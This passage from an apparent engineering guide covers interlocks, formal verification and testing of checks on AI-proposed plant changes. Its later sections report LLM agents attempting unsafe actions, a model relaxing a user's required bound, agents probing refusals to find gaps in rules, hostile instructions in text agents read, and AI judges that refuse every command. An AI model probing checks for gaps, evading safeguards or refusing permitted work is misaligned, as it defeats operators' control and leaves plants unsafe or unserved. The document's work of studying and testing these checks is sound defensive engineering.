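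People also need to bypass trips for legitimate reasons. Kenexis gives the example of a pump that shuts down when the flow is too low. There is no flow before the pump starts, so the trip would prevent it from starting. The designer therefore adds a start-up bypass, preferably one that ends automatically. Repairs may also need bypasses. If someone forgets to remove one, the plant runs normally and nobody notices that its protection is missing.

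IEC 61511 requires a key or password for bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure that tells operators when a bypass is active. Such reminders matter more when an AI proposes changes, because engineers may have allowed wide tuning ranges on the assumption that the trip works. The program that manages trials on the tank could read the position of the bypass switch and block every trial while the trip is bypassed.

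A trip also responds only to what its sensors measure. On 19 September 2008, engineers were increasing the current through a chain of LHC magnets, without any beam, when a faulty joint between two cables failed. According to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, the existing protection worked as expected and began to shut the circuit down, but within a second electric arcs had punctured the vessel that held the magnets' liquid helium. About 6 tonnes of helium escaped, and CERN had to remove 53 magnets for cleaning and repair.

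The investigators later found that the area around the joint had warmed by up to 0.04 °C during a test a few days earlier, which implied an electrical resistance about 600 times normal for a joint. The data therefore contained a warning, but no interlock used it. CERN added protection for all such joints, and this protection came into operation in spring 2010. Sakharov adds that the helium escaped much faster than in the worst case in the earlier risk analysis.

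An interlock's sensors may also not cover every known hazard. In 2010, according to Holzer, the Large Hadron Collider's beam-loss monitors could not be relied on to prevent damage to at least four of its collimators. Other interlocks, which measured the collimators' positions and temperatures, protected them instead.

Adding a hardware interlock for each new hazard takes time, so CERN supplements its hardware with a software interlock system. The software can combine data from the whole accelerator, and engineers can add a new test quickly. It takes seconds to react, while the fastest beam-loss measurement takes 40 microseconds. It is therefore useful for spotting problems as they develop, but too slow to replace the hardware in a sudden failure. The tank could have a similar rule that raises an alarm when its two thermometers disagree by more than 3 °C.

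Finally, an AI can do harm without reaching any safety limit. If a product spoils above 75 °C, an AI that raises the setpoint to 80 °C can ruin every batch without activating the trip, which is there to protect the vessel. The range check in the write path would also accept 80 °C, because it is within the permitted range. To protect the product too, an engineer has to give that product a lower maximum setpoint.

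## Proving that a constraint holds for every permitted proposal

The calculation behind the tank's hardwired trip assumes full power and never mentions the controller, so it holds whatever the controller does. Engineers can prove statements about software in the same way. They treat the AI's proposal as an arbitrary input at every step and show that the constraint holds for all possible inputs:

for every permitted start and every sequence of proposals θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … in Θ, the constraint holds at all times

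Proving that a constraint holds for every permitted proposal does not require a model of the AI. As long as the AI can act only through its proposals, the proof still holds if the AI is careless, malicious or replaced by a newer version.

### An invariant for the tank's modes

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. An engineer can prove one by induction, showing that the statement holds in the starting state and that every permitted step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. The proof covers any number of steps.

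Suppose engineers add a second contactor to the tank's heater cable, in series with the hardwired one, and let the PLC operate it. Pressing start closes this contactor, a stop or a trip opens it, and no other event changes it. The invariant is

while the mode is tripped, the PLC's contactor is open

The tank starts in idle, so the statement is true at first because the mode isn't tripped. The steps come from the tank's two transition tables:

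| Step | Why the statement is true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | The mode is heating |
| Heating to holding, or back | The mode is not tripped |
| Stop | The mode is idle |
| Trip | The same step opens the contactor |
| Reset | The mode is idle |
| Any step in the proposal's table | It changes neither the mode nor the contactor |

The last row covers the AI's actions. Steps in the proposal's table can change the gains, the stored error and the setpoint, but the proof does not depend on their values, so it holds even if the AI proposes a negative gain or a thousand changes in a row.

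Some true statements fail this test. In the tank example, the PLC's contactor is always open while the mode is idle. But that statement alone doesn't rule out a closed contactor while the mode is tripped, and a reset from that state would make the statement false, because a reset changes the mode to idle without touching the contactor. The solution is to prove the stronger statement that the contactor is open in both the idle and tripped modes, which every step preserves. On larger programs, finding a strong enough statement is often the hardest part of the proof.

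### Model checking

A model checker automates this work. It takes a mathematical model of the program and a precise requirement, then checks the requirement against every combination of inputs and every sequence of steps. If the requirement can fail, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes it fail. *Formal verification of industrial control systems* (Darvas, 2016) compares this with testing, using a function that adds two numbers. A test checks whether 5 and 3 give 8, while a model checker can look for any two inputs that give a negative result.

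Suppose a programmer adds a remote reset to save staff a walk to the tank. When the command arrives in tripped mode, the program closes the PLC's contactor immediately, but it changes the mode to idle only if the reading is below 80 °C. A checker would return a counterexample like this:

| Scan | Inputs | Mode afterwards | PLC's contactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Idle | Open |
| 1 | Trip signal on, reading 91 °C | Tripped | Open |
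| 2 | Remote reset on, reading 91 °C | Tripped | Closed |

A scan is one cycle of the PLC. The checker found a trip from idle, which is unusual, because it treats every input as arbitrary and this is the shortest failure. The second scan could also follow a real overheating. On the real tank, the hardwired contactor would still keep the heater off, so staff might not notice the fault until that contactor failed too. The programmer can fix the fault by making a reset change only the mode, so that the contactor stays open until someone presses start.

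Some checkers search only a limited number of scans. At 100 ms per scan, a search of 1,000 scans covers 100 seconds, but the tank's 30-minute trial takes 18,000 scans. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) avoids this limit with k-induction. The tool shows that the requirement holds for the first k scans, and then that whenever it holds for k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. With k = 1, this is the ordinary induction used for the tank.

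A checker can also approve a program because its model omits part of it. An earlier version of the same tool left out the timers in a traffic-light controller. In the model, the orange light could never come on, so the safety requirements held trivially. Engineers can guard against this by running the checker on a statement they know is false, such as "the tank never reaches holding", because the model must be wrong if the proof succeeds.

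### PLCverif on real interlock programs

CERN developed PLCverif, a model-checking tool for PLC programs, in 2019. According to *PLCverif* (2022), writing the mathematical model by hand had been one of the main obstacles for PLC programmers, so the tool translates their code into a model automatically. It also simplifies the model to leave fewer states to search.

CERN had already used an earlier version on a program that decides whether a test of a superconducting magnet may start. Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela (2016), in *Formal Verification of Safety PLC Based Control Software*, checked about 9,500 instructions against 24 requirements in 43 minutes. They also compared the program with a complete formal specification. Together, the two methods revealed 14 problems before the program went into use. Four were misunderstood requirements, and seven of the others could have affected safety,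 for example by permitting a test that should have been blocked. The engineers judged that their usual testing could not realistically have found six of the problems.

The closest parallel to an AI's proposals is the set of configuration values in the system that keeps people away from the beam of the Super Proton Synchrotron, another CERN accelerator. The system's 16 access zones run the same program with different values for settings such as which doors are installed. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) left these values arbitrary, so each proof covers every configuration, including future ones. One module of about 700 lines had some 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations of inputs and configuration values. PLCverif took 41 seconds to prove that the module met its 16 requirements.

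In a second module, of about 1,200 lines, the tool found several mismatches between the program and its specification. One came from a variable missing from the specification. Another came from a bug in the program's conditions for releasing an access key, which the engineers fixed before the system went into operation. Some other modules were too large for the tool to check.

PLCverif has also helped check a real counterpart of the tank's remote reset. At ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in France, operators sometimes need to override an interlock from a screen, for example during maintenance. The PLC should accept the override only after receiving three messages in the right order. *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications* (Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, 2017) describes the first results. The program had about 1,500 lines and more than 150 variables. The checker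 found sequences in which an override took effect even though some messages had arrived out of order, and others in which the PLC ignored a request to abort.

The engineers had not yet determined whether these were program faults, gaps in the requirements or errors in the model. The model also left out the operators' software, which has its own checks. The results are good evidence that the tool finds cases people overlook, but they don't show that the finished system was unsafe.

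### One Lyapunov function for all permitted gains

A temperature loop needs a different kind of proof because its state changes continuously. The proof must also cover rapid changes between permitted gains. A common Lyapunov function, which is a single quantity that keeps falling under every permitted setting, meets both requirements.

Let x list how far the plant is from rest, and suppose the controlled plant obeys dx/dt = A(θ)x, where θ contains the gains. The quantity V = xᵀPx then changes at the rate

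xᵀ [A(θ)ᵀP + P A(θ)] x

If this is negative for every θ in Θ and every x except zero, V always falls, even if the gains change every second.

Checking every permitted θ would be impossible, but checking the corners of the permitted set is often enough. Suppose each gain has its own range and A is affine in the gains, meaning that each entry is a constant plus multiples of the gains. Any permitted θ is then a weighted average of the corners. The matrix in square brackets is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so if V falls at every corner, it falls for every permitted θ.

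Leaving out the thermometer's delay and the heater's cut-offs keeps the tank's matrices small. The adjustable gains are K and K/Tᵢ, because the equations are affine in these but not in Tᵢ. The program must also store the integral term as a heater fraction instead of an accumulated error, so that the term's resting value stays at 0.417 when the gains change.

Let x be the temperature minus 70 °C, and let z be 120 times the stored fraction's distance from 0.417. With time τ measured in units of 600 seconds, the tank obeys

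dx/dτ = −ax + z
dz/dτ = −bx

where a = 1 + 120K and b = 72,000 K/Tᵢ. Suppose K may range from 0.05 to 0.1 and K/Tᵢ from 1/12,000 to 1/6,000 per second. Then a ranges from 7 to 13, and b from 6 to 12. One suitable function is

V = 8x² − 2xz + 2z²

which falls whenever

(8 + a − 2b)² < 32a − 4b

| K | Tᵢ | a | b | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 s | 7 | 6 | 9 | 200 |
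| 0.1 | 1,200 s | 13 | 6 | 81 | 392 |
| 0.05 | 300 s | 7 | 12 | 81 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 600 s | 13 | 12 | 9 | 368 |

The condition holds at all four corners, so this simplified tank is stable however an AI moves the gains within the two ranges.

The function V also bounds the temperature. If the tank starts within 4 °C of the setpoint and the stored fraction is at rest, V starts at no more than 128 and can't rise. The temperature then stays within 4.2 °C of 70 °C, and the heater never reaches its cut-offs, so leaving them out doesn't affect the result. A cold start begins 50 °C from the setpoint and needs a separate argument. So does a change of setpoint, which moves the resting point.

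The proof for the real tank must include the 30-second delay. If the program runs every 10 seconds, the state must include the three previous temperatures, so P becomes a 5 × 5 matrix. A similar corner test applies. A common Lyapunov function may not exist even when every fixed setting is stable. In that case, engineers can narrow the ranges or limit how often the gains may change.

### Reachability analysis

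Reachability analysis follows a set of plant conditions instead of a single path. A program starts with every condition the plant might be in and computes a set that contains every condition it could be in after one control period. The program repeats this until a new set lies inside the earlier ones. At this point, called a fixpoint, the plant can't reach any condition outside the sets already computed. If none of those sets contains an unsafe condition, the plant can never reach one.

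Suppose a fixed device on the tank limits the heater to 60% of full power, and the room stays at 20 °C. The analysis starts with all temperatures from 20 to 92 °C. At 92 °C, 60% power only balances the heat loss, and at 20 °C the tank is at room temperature and can't cool further. Every command therefore keeps the temperature in this range, so the analysis reaches a fixpoint at the first step. This proves that the tank stays below 95 °C under any controller. In a room at 25 °C, the upper end of the range would be 97 °C and the proof would fail.

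For most plants, the exact set of reachable states is too complicated to compute, so programs use a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the constraint holds. But the extra volume can build up until the set includes an unsafe state that the plant would never reach, and then the analysis can't show whether the constraint holds.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce this pessimism while the plant runs. They compute an initial recoverable set for the fallback controller with the reachability tool HyPro, and treat the new controller as a black box. If the new controller's next command would take the plant outside the set, their program tries to prove that the fallback could still recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the proved conditions to the set and allows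 the command. If the proof fails, the program can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set and add that sequence to the fallback controller. If the search also fails, the fallback takes over.

They tested the method in simulation on two connected water tanks and a racing car. Neither tank's water level was allowed to exceed 0.8 m, and if the second tank fell below 0.12 m, it had to be refilled to 0.3 m within 30 time units. When the new controller never added water, the fallback took over periodically, just before the deadline became impossible to meet.

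For the car, computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary switching decision took about 10 ms. The car needed many extensions on its first lap and far fewer later, because it kept returning to conditions the program had already proved safe. Repairing the fallback was much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours on a model of one Formula 1 track and 18 hours on another, so the researchers recommend doing repairs in a simulator before deployment.

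These times would be short enough for the heated tank, whose decision rule runs every 10 seconds. But the proofs depend on the model, and the car's model allowed instant changes of speed. On a real car, the program could therefore add conditions to the recoverable set even though the brakes could not save the car from them.

### Certificates for controllers designed by a language model

A solver can also produce a proof together with a new controller. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, present a system that starts from plain-language requirements such as fast settling and good rejection of disturbances. A language model turns these into numerical targets. One is for γ, a bound on how strongly disturbances can affect the plant's output:

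energy of the output ≤ γ² × energy of the disturbance

A smaller γ means a stronger guarantee. The solver searches for a matrix P and a set of gains that satisfy an inequality similar to the one for the tank, with extra terms for disturbances. If it finds them, P is the certificate. Another program can check the certificate without any information about how the language model chose the targets.

The system then tests the controller in 50 simulations. If the response is too slow or overshoots too far, the language model revises the targets and the solver computes new gains and a new certificate. On 14 benchmark plants, the system found a stabilising controller every time. A single run of the solver, without revisions, succeeded on 57%.

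The system also sets a floor under γ, because minimizing γ can make the response worse. The floor rises by a fixed formula after a failed test, but never above 90% of the target. The floor doesn't protect the user's original requirement, because the language model may loosen the target. The model is instructed to relax γ by 20 to 30% when the solver finds no solution. If a user asks for a γ of 20 and the model changes it to 26, the new certificate can be valid but prove less than the user wanted. For a safety requirement, the largest acceptable γ should be in a file that the language model can't edit.

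The published example also shows why it is worth checking the final gains independently. The solver's constraint should have made every disturbance die away at a rate of at least 0.244 per second, but the first design has a rate of 0.21. Either the solver did not apply the constraint as described or one of the numbers is wrong. The final design meets the required rate but overshoots by 34% instead of the requested 10%, because the certificate doesn't cover overshoot. The certificates also assume that the plant is linear and matches its model exactly, and that the actuators have no limits, so a certified controller for the heated tank could still cause windup.

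### Noticing when the plant no longer fits the model

A program can check a proof's assumptions while the plant runs. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such checks from the model used in the proof. After each control period, a monitor tests whether the latest measurements could have followed from the previous ones under that model. If not, the proof no longer applies to the plant.

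Suppose the tank gets its second heating element, which raises the 120 in its equation to 160. The controller then holds 70 °C with 31% power instead of 42%. According to the original model, a tank at 70 °C with 31% power should cool by about 1.2 °C in a minute. A monitor would therefore detect the change during normal operation, long before a controller fault required the hardwired trip to act.

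The response to such an alarm shouldn't depend on the same model. A fallback controller's recoverable set may be wrong for the altered tank, so opening the contactor is safer than switching to the fallback.

### What a proof leaves out

*The model can omit something important.* If the model leaves out the thermometer's delay, the tank's equations are stable at any positive gain. The method used above would then certify every K from 0.05 to 0.5, using V = 20x² − 2xz + 4z² and the same range for K/Tᵢ. The algebra would be correct, but the real tank has the delay and becomes unstable at a K of about 0.267.

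*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN checked the personnel access system of GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program used proprietary functions whose code the engineers couldn't read, so they wrote their own versions and compared them with the manufacturer's simulator. One function required about 100 lines of code and six test sequences of 25 cycles each. The proof depends on the engineers' versions also matching the manufacturer's in cases nobody simulated.

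Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that the most frequent discrepancy across CERN's projects was an incomplete requirement for a program that worked as its designers intended. In one simplified example, a state machine didn't specify what to do if requests for automatic mode and forced mode arrived together.

An error in a requirement can also make a correct program look faulty. Dantas and colleagues checked a program that runs one motor and then switches to a second. They required that the two motors never run together and that the second never run while the first is off. Together, these rules forbid the second motor from running at all, which defeats the program's purpose. The checker correctly found a violation of the second rule, but the researchers called it a real safety defect. Their suggested fix would still leave the second motor running alone.

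Even if the model and requirement are correct, the proof covers only the program, not the equipment. The PLC compiler and the model checker may also contain errors. The tank's invariant describes only one output bit. If an electrician connects that output to the wrong terminal, or if the contacts weld together, the bit can be off while the heater is on.

A later change can invalidate one proof and leave the others intact. For the tank:

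| Change | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|
| New gains within the permitted set | Nothing |
| A wider permitted set | The common Lyapunov function |
| A new row or guard in a transition table | The model checking of both tables |
| A new control law | The common Lyapunov function |
| A new fallback controller | The recoverable set |
| A higher trip value | The trip calculation |
| A second heating element | The Lyapunov function, the recoverable set and the trip calculation |
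| A new compiler version | Tests that the compiled program matches its source |

Engineers can automate much of the work for changes to the program. A report from CERN describes running PLCverif automatically whenever someone submits new code. If an AI proposed a new transition table for the tank, the same setup could reject it before an engineer had to read it.

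## Testing interlocks and checks by injecting faults and bad proposals

A proof about the tank's program assumes that the thermometer reads correctly, that the contactor opens and that the PLC runs the version that engineers verified. But thermometers can drift, valves that haven't moved for years can stick, and a technician may load an old program after a repair. Engineers look for such faults by deliberately creating the dangerous condition, or a harmless imitation of it, and checking that the protection responds.

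### Tests before start-up

In a factory acceptance test, engineers at the supplier's workshop connect the finished control cabinet to switches and signal generators and check it against the written requirements. For the tank, they would try every event in every mode, including events that should have no effect, such as pressing reset while the reading is above 80 °C.

A site acceptance test repeats the important cases after installation, with the real sensors, cables and actuators. It can reveal wiring and labelling errors that don't exist in the workshop, like the swapped gas valves on Penkov and colleagues' coating machine. Engineers can also compare the fingerprint of the program in the PLC with the verified version's, and repeat the comparison whenever anyone loads new code.

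Some faults are too dangerous to create on a working plant. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real PLC to a computer that simulates the plant and exchanges electrical signals with the PLC in real time. For the tank, the simulator would solve the temperature equation and send the PLC an imitation thermometer signal. An engineer could then freeze that signal at 70 °C during a trial of new gains and see whether the PLC rolls the trial back, without heating any real liquid.

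A software-only test is cheaper but leaves out the PLC itself. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for PLC programs written by language models, runs each program against a simulated plant. Its results don't show how a program would behave on a particular manufacturer's PLC, and its developers have not compared the simulated plants with measurements from real ones.

### Proof tests of the hardwired trip

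A fault in the hardwired trip can stay hidden until the day the trip has to act. A proof test is a periodic test that looks for such faults. For the tank, it could have these steps:

1. Warm the trip's thermometer in a calibrated bath and note the temperature at which the relay opens.
2. Time the thermometer's response and the opening of the contactor. The trip calculation allows 30 seconds and 5 seconds for them.
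3. Check that the heater current is zero. If there are two contactors in series, test each one alone, because a working contactor hides welded contacts in the other.
4. Press reset while the thermometer is still hot. The heater must stay off.
5. Disconnect a thermometer wire. The heater must go off.
6. Record the results before adjusting anything, then remove any bypass.

The bath matters because many faults are in the sensor, and feeding a simulated 91 °C signal into the relay tests everything except the thermometer. With a trip value of 90 °C, the tank stays below 95 °C at full power if the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, but not if it reads 3 °C too low. An alarm that compares the tank's two thermometers should therefore go off when they differ by 2 °C, not the 3 °C suggested earlier.

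Fully testing a shut-off valve means closing it, which stops production. On a gas-fired heater, operators can instead close the fuel valve part of the way and open it again while the burner keeps running. This partial-stroke test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes completely, so the full test is still needed, though less often. The partial test can also shut the plant down by accident, so some operators leave the equipment for it unused.

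### Probability of failure on demand

Each time the tank gets too hot, it places a demand on the trip. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the trip doesn't work when that happens. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, meaning those that disable the trip without anyone noticing. At a time t after a successful test, the chance that the trip has failed is about λt. Averaged over a test interval T, this gives

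PFDavg ≈ λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the trip is tested once a year, T is 8,760 hours and the average probability that the trip fails to act on demand is about 0.0044, or roughly one demand in 230.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. It uses the probability of failure when demands come no more than once a year, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures when they come more often:

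| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's 0.0044 is in the band for level 2, but the standard also sets design and management requirements that must be met whatever the failure rate.

The formula assumes that the yearly test finds every failure. If it finds only a share c, and a complete test at a longer interval T₂ finds the rest, the average becomes

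PFDavg ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

If the yearly test skips the thermometer, which accounts for 30% of dangerous failures, and nobody replaces or fully tests it for ten years, the average probability of failure on demand rises to 0.016, which is only safety integrity level 1. By the same formula, a valve with the same λ and a full test every four years averages 0.018. Adding a partial-stroke test every three months that finds 70% of the failures lowers this to 0.006.

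### Why bad proposals still cost something

The expected number of dangerous events is the number of demands multiplied by the probability that the trip fails. Suppose the tank has overheated about once in ten years. The trip then leaves

0.1 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.00044 dangerous events a year

or about one in 2,300 years. Now an AI tunes the plant to run nearer its limits, and demands rise to two a year. The same calculation gives 0.0088 events a year, or about one in 110 years. The trip is as reliable as before, but the tank is less safe.

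At two demands a year, the low-demand formula no longer applies. It counts both demands that a failed trip might meet in a year, although the first would normally reveal the fault or destroy the vessel. If demands arrive at random and someone repairs the trip after the first missed one, the rate is about 0.005 events a year, still more than ten times the original rate. The trip's level under the standard also now depends on its hourly failure rate, which at 10⁻⁶ per hour puts it in level 1, although the trip itself has not changed.

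Bad proposals therefore still add risk, even with an interlock. If the owner accepts one dangerous event in a thousand years, the interlock can face only about 0.23 demands a year, so one trip caused by a bad gain uses up more than four years' allowance. With two demands a year, monthly testing would reduce dangerous events to about 0.0007 a year. But each test interrupts production and gives someone a chance to leave a bypass in place, so it's usually better to stop the proposals that cause the demands.

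### Crafted proposals for the software checks

A program that checks proposals can have wrong or missing rules, so engineers test it by submitting proposals it should reject. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a test of a program that checks a language model's proposals against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of how its pipes, valves and sensors connect. The program confirms that the named device exists and can be operated, checks that the action fits the device's fail-safe position, and traces the action's downstream effects. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

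Schall wrote 43 faulty proposals, and the program caught all of them. In 50 further runs across five simulated scenarios, a language model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The program again caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covers, which are structural faults and listed forbidden actions. The result therefore doesn't extend to harmful actions that nobody listed.

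A good test list therefore starts from the kinds of mistake that a proposer could make. For the tank's gains, it might begin like this:

| Proposal | Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| K = −0.05, Tᵢ = 600 s | Wrong sign | The range check rejects it |
| K = "not a number" | Failed calculation | The range check rejects it |
| K = 0.13, Tᵢ = 30 s | Unstable pair | The joint rule rejects it |
| K = 0.05, Tᵢ = 60 s | 60 minutes mistaken for 60 seconds | The simulated cold start rejects it |
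| K = 0.06, Tᵢ = 600 s, with the simulator switched off | A check can't run | The program refuses the change |
| K = 0.06, Tᵢ = 600 s | None | The program accepts it |

The fourth row is a unit error that happens to fall inside the permitted range, so testing the range check alone would miss it.

A test report should give results separately for each kind of fault, because a single total can hide a weak result. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) tested a check on commands to small devices with 675 calls recorded from real language models. In one category, the text that the model read contained hostile instructions. The check stopped all seven calls to reboot the device, but only 118 of the 153 calls that copied the hostile text into a label.

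*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a paper on data for European train control, recommends reporting how many of the known rules a check implements. Errors get through when a rule is missing or wrong. The count doesn't cover hazards for which nobody has written a rule.

### Counting attempts

If no harmful action reaches a check during a test, the test will record no failures whether or not the check works. In one evaluation, Hossain and Mahmud used hostile web pages to try to make an agent take harmful actions in six cases. None succeeded, but the agent never attempted a harmful action, so the result was no evidence that the safeguard worked.

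*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) shows how much an unchallenged test can hide. It compared two safeguards, B2 and B1+, around the same language model with simulated tools, in 24 episodes of each kind:

| Episodes | Safeguard | Unsafe attempts | Blocked | Hazardous actions carried out | Completed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Normal | B1+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
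| Ambiguous | B2 | 37 | 37 | 0 | 13 |
| Ambiguous | B1+ | 13 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Drift | B2 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| Drift | B1+ | 15 | 9 | 6 | 17 |

The two safeguards, B1+ and B2, look identical in the normal episodes. In the difficult episodes, B2 completed at least as many as B1+ but handed 18 to a person, compared with 4 for B1+.

The measured benefit of a check also depends on which model proposes the actions. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a check on customer-service actions could have caught a violation in about 3% of episodes with two of the models and in 24% with two others. An engineer who tested only the first two models might conclude that the check adds little, and then switch to a model that needs it.

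Attempted violations are also a warning, even when blocked, because they will take effect if the model finds a way around the check. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, under one kind of stress, Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41% because the surrounding system stopped about half of the attempts.

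Before counting results, testers should confirm that a forbidden change would succeed without the check. Hossain and Mahmud first wrote every protected setting to a scratch copy with the protection removed, so that they wouldn't mistake a broken tool's failure to make a change for restraint. For the tank, an engineer could do this on a spare PLC by writing K = −0.05 and reading it back.

What a test counts can distort its result in either direction. *Alpha* (2026), a study of faults in robot manipulation, recorded 124 safety violations in one test condition, but they came from only two incidents that the monitor kept detecting. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes the opposite error. Its developers damaged 233 pieces of work to test their checking programs, and the programs returned "not judged" for 84 of them. Those cases were left out of the total, and the success rate for the rest looked perfect.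 A test report should count undecided cases separately.

### Including legitimate proposals

Schall's result of 43 out of 43 measures only whether the program missed faults. A program that rejected everything would get the same result, so the test also needs proposals that the program should accept.

Whether a check should accept a proposal can depend on the plant's condition as well as on the proposal. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models as judges of commands to industrial controllers. They presented each of 15 commands with one plant state in which it was safe and one in which it wasn't. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable in their mixing tank at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. A model received credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

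In the full set of 50 cases, 33 were unsafe, so a judge that always refused was right 66% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 50%, and it solved no pairs. One model refused every case when it saw only the command. When it also saw the rules and the plant's state, it solved 13 of the 15 pairs, but another model still solved none. A program that applied the rules directly solved all 15, as expected, because the same rules had defined the right answers.

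Wrongful refusals can do harm. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that rejecting every command would keep the agent from causing damage but also from rescuing a failing plant. Rosenthal's check on the distillation column rejected nearly every command in some scenarios. Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion check refused none of the ordinary scripts in its test campaign.

Violations can also fall because an agent makes fewer changes. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks, therefore reports the number of changes alongside the violations. In its airline tasks, the agent made 1.41 changes per simulation without checks and 0.46 with them, yet it succeeded more often with checks because two-thirds of the unchecked changes had broken the policy. The success rate is needed to distinguish this result from that of a check that only obstructs the agent.

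In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate", rather than yes or no, as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. They also state that no score on the benchmark amounts to safety certification or permission to run a plant.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a check lets through a fraction p of forbidden proposals. The chance that it stops n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

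p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a check stops all n independent test attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. If the 65 attempts that Hossain and Mahmud's configuration check stopped were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 4.5%.

| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 65 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
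| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For the tank, 4.5% is far too high. If an AI submitted one forbidden proposal a day, about 16 a year could get through. If each of them led to overheating, keeping demands on the trip down to 0.1 a year would require a failure rate below 0.03%, and showing that would take nearly 11,000 attempts without a failure. For a simple rule, it is better to prove that the code always enforces it and use tests to look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions. *APEXA* (2026), which covers motor commands at an X-ray facility, likewise bases its safety claim on fixed code that runs before every command, rather than on its 200 tests, which produced no failures. That is reasonable for the limits written in the code, but it provides no evidence about hazards outside them.

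The bound also assumes that future proposals resemble the tested ones. An AI that adapts can break this assumption even without hostile intent. In Joo and Kim's runs on the air-drying plant, the agents learned the limits from the refusals, so each refusal changed what they tried next. Naming the broken rule after each refusal, as the ion-source system of Shi and colleagues does, helps the AI find a permitted setting but also helps it find any gap in the rules.

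Suppose the program that checks proposals applies the joint rule but doesn't simulate a cold start. An AI looking for a faster response keeps shortening Tᵢ until the program refuses. It may then settle on K = 0.05 with Tᵢ = 60 s, which passes the rule but overheats the tank at the next cold start. Random proposals would rarely fall so close to the rule's limit, so testing with them would underestimate the danger. Engineers can instead run a search program that looks for settings that pass every check but still overheat a simulated tank.

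Deliberate adversaries are even harder to rule out by testing. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite assessment can exclude an adversary that behaves normally until certification and attacks afterwards.

Repeated attempts weaken the bound in another way. Hossain and Mahmud ran the same 12 wordings many times, six for each type of request, and put the effective sample for each type nearer to six than to the 36 runs. If m is the average number of attempts per wording and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same wording, a common approximation for the effective number of attempts is

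n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 65 attempts spread over 12 wordings, m is about 5.4. If ρ is 0.5, the 65 attempts count as about 20 independent ones, and the bound rises from 4.5% to 14%. If repeats add no information, only 12 attempts count, and the bound is 22%. Running the same 12 requests another hundred times would barely lower the bound, but adding 100 new requests would lower it substantially.
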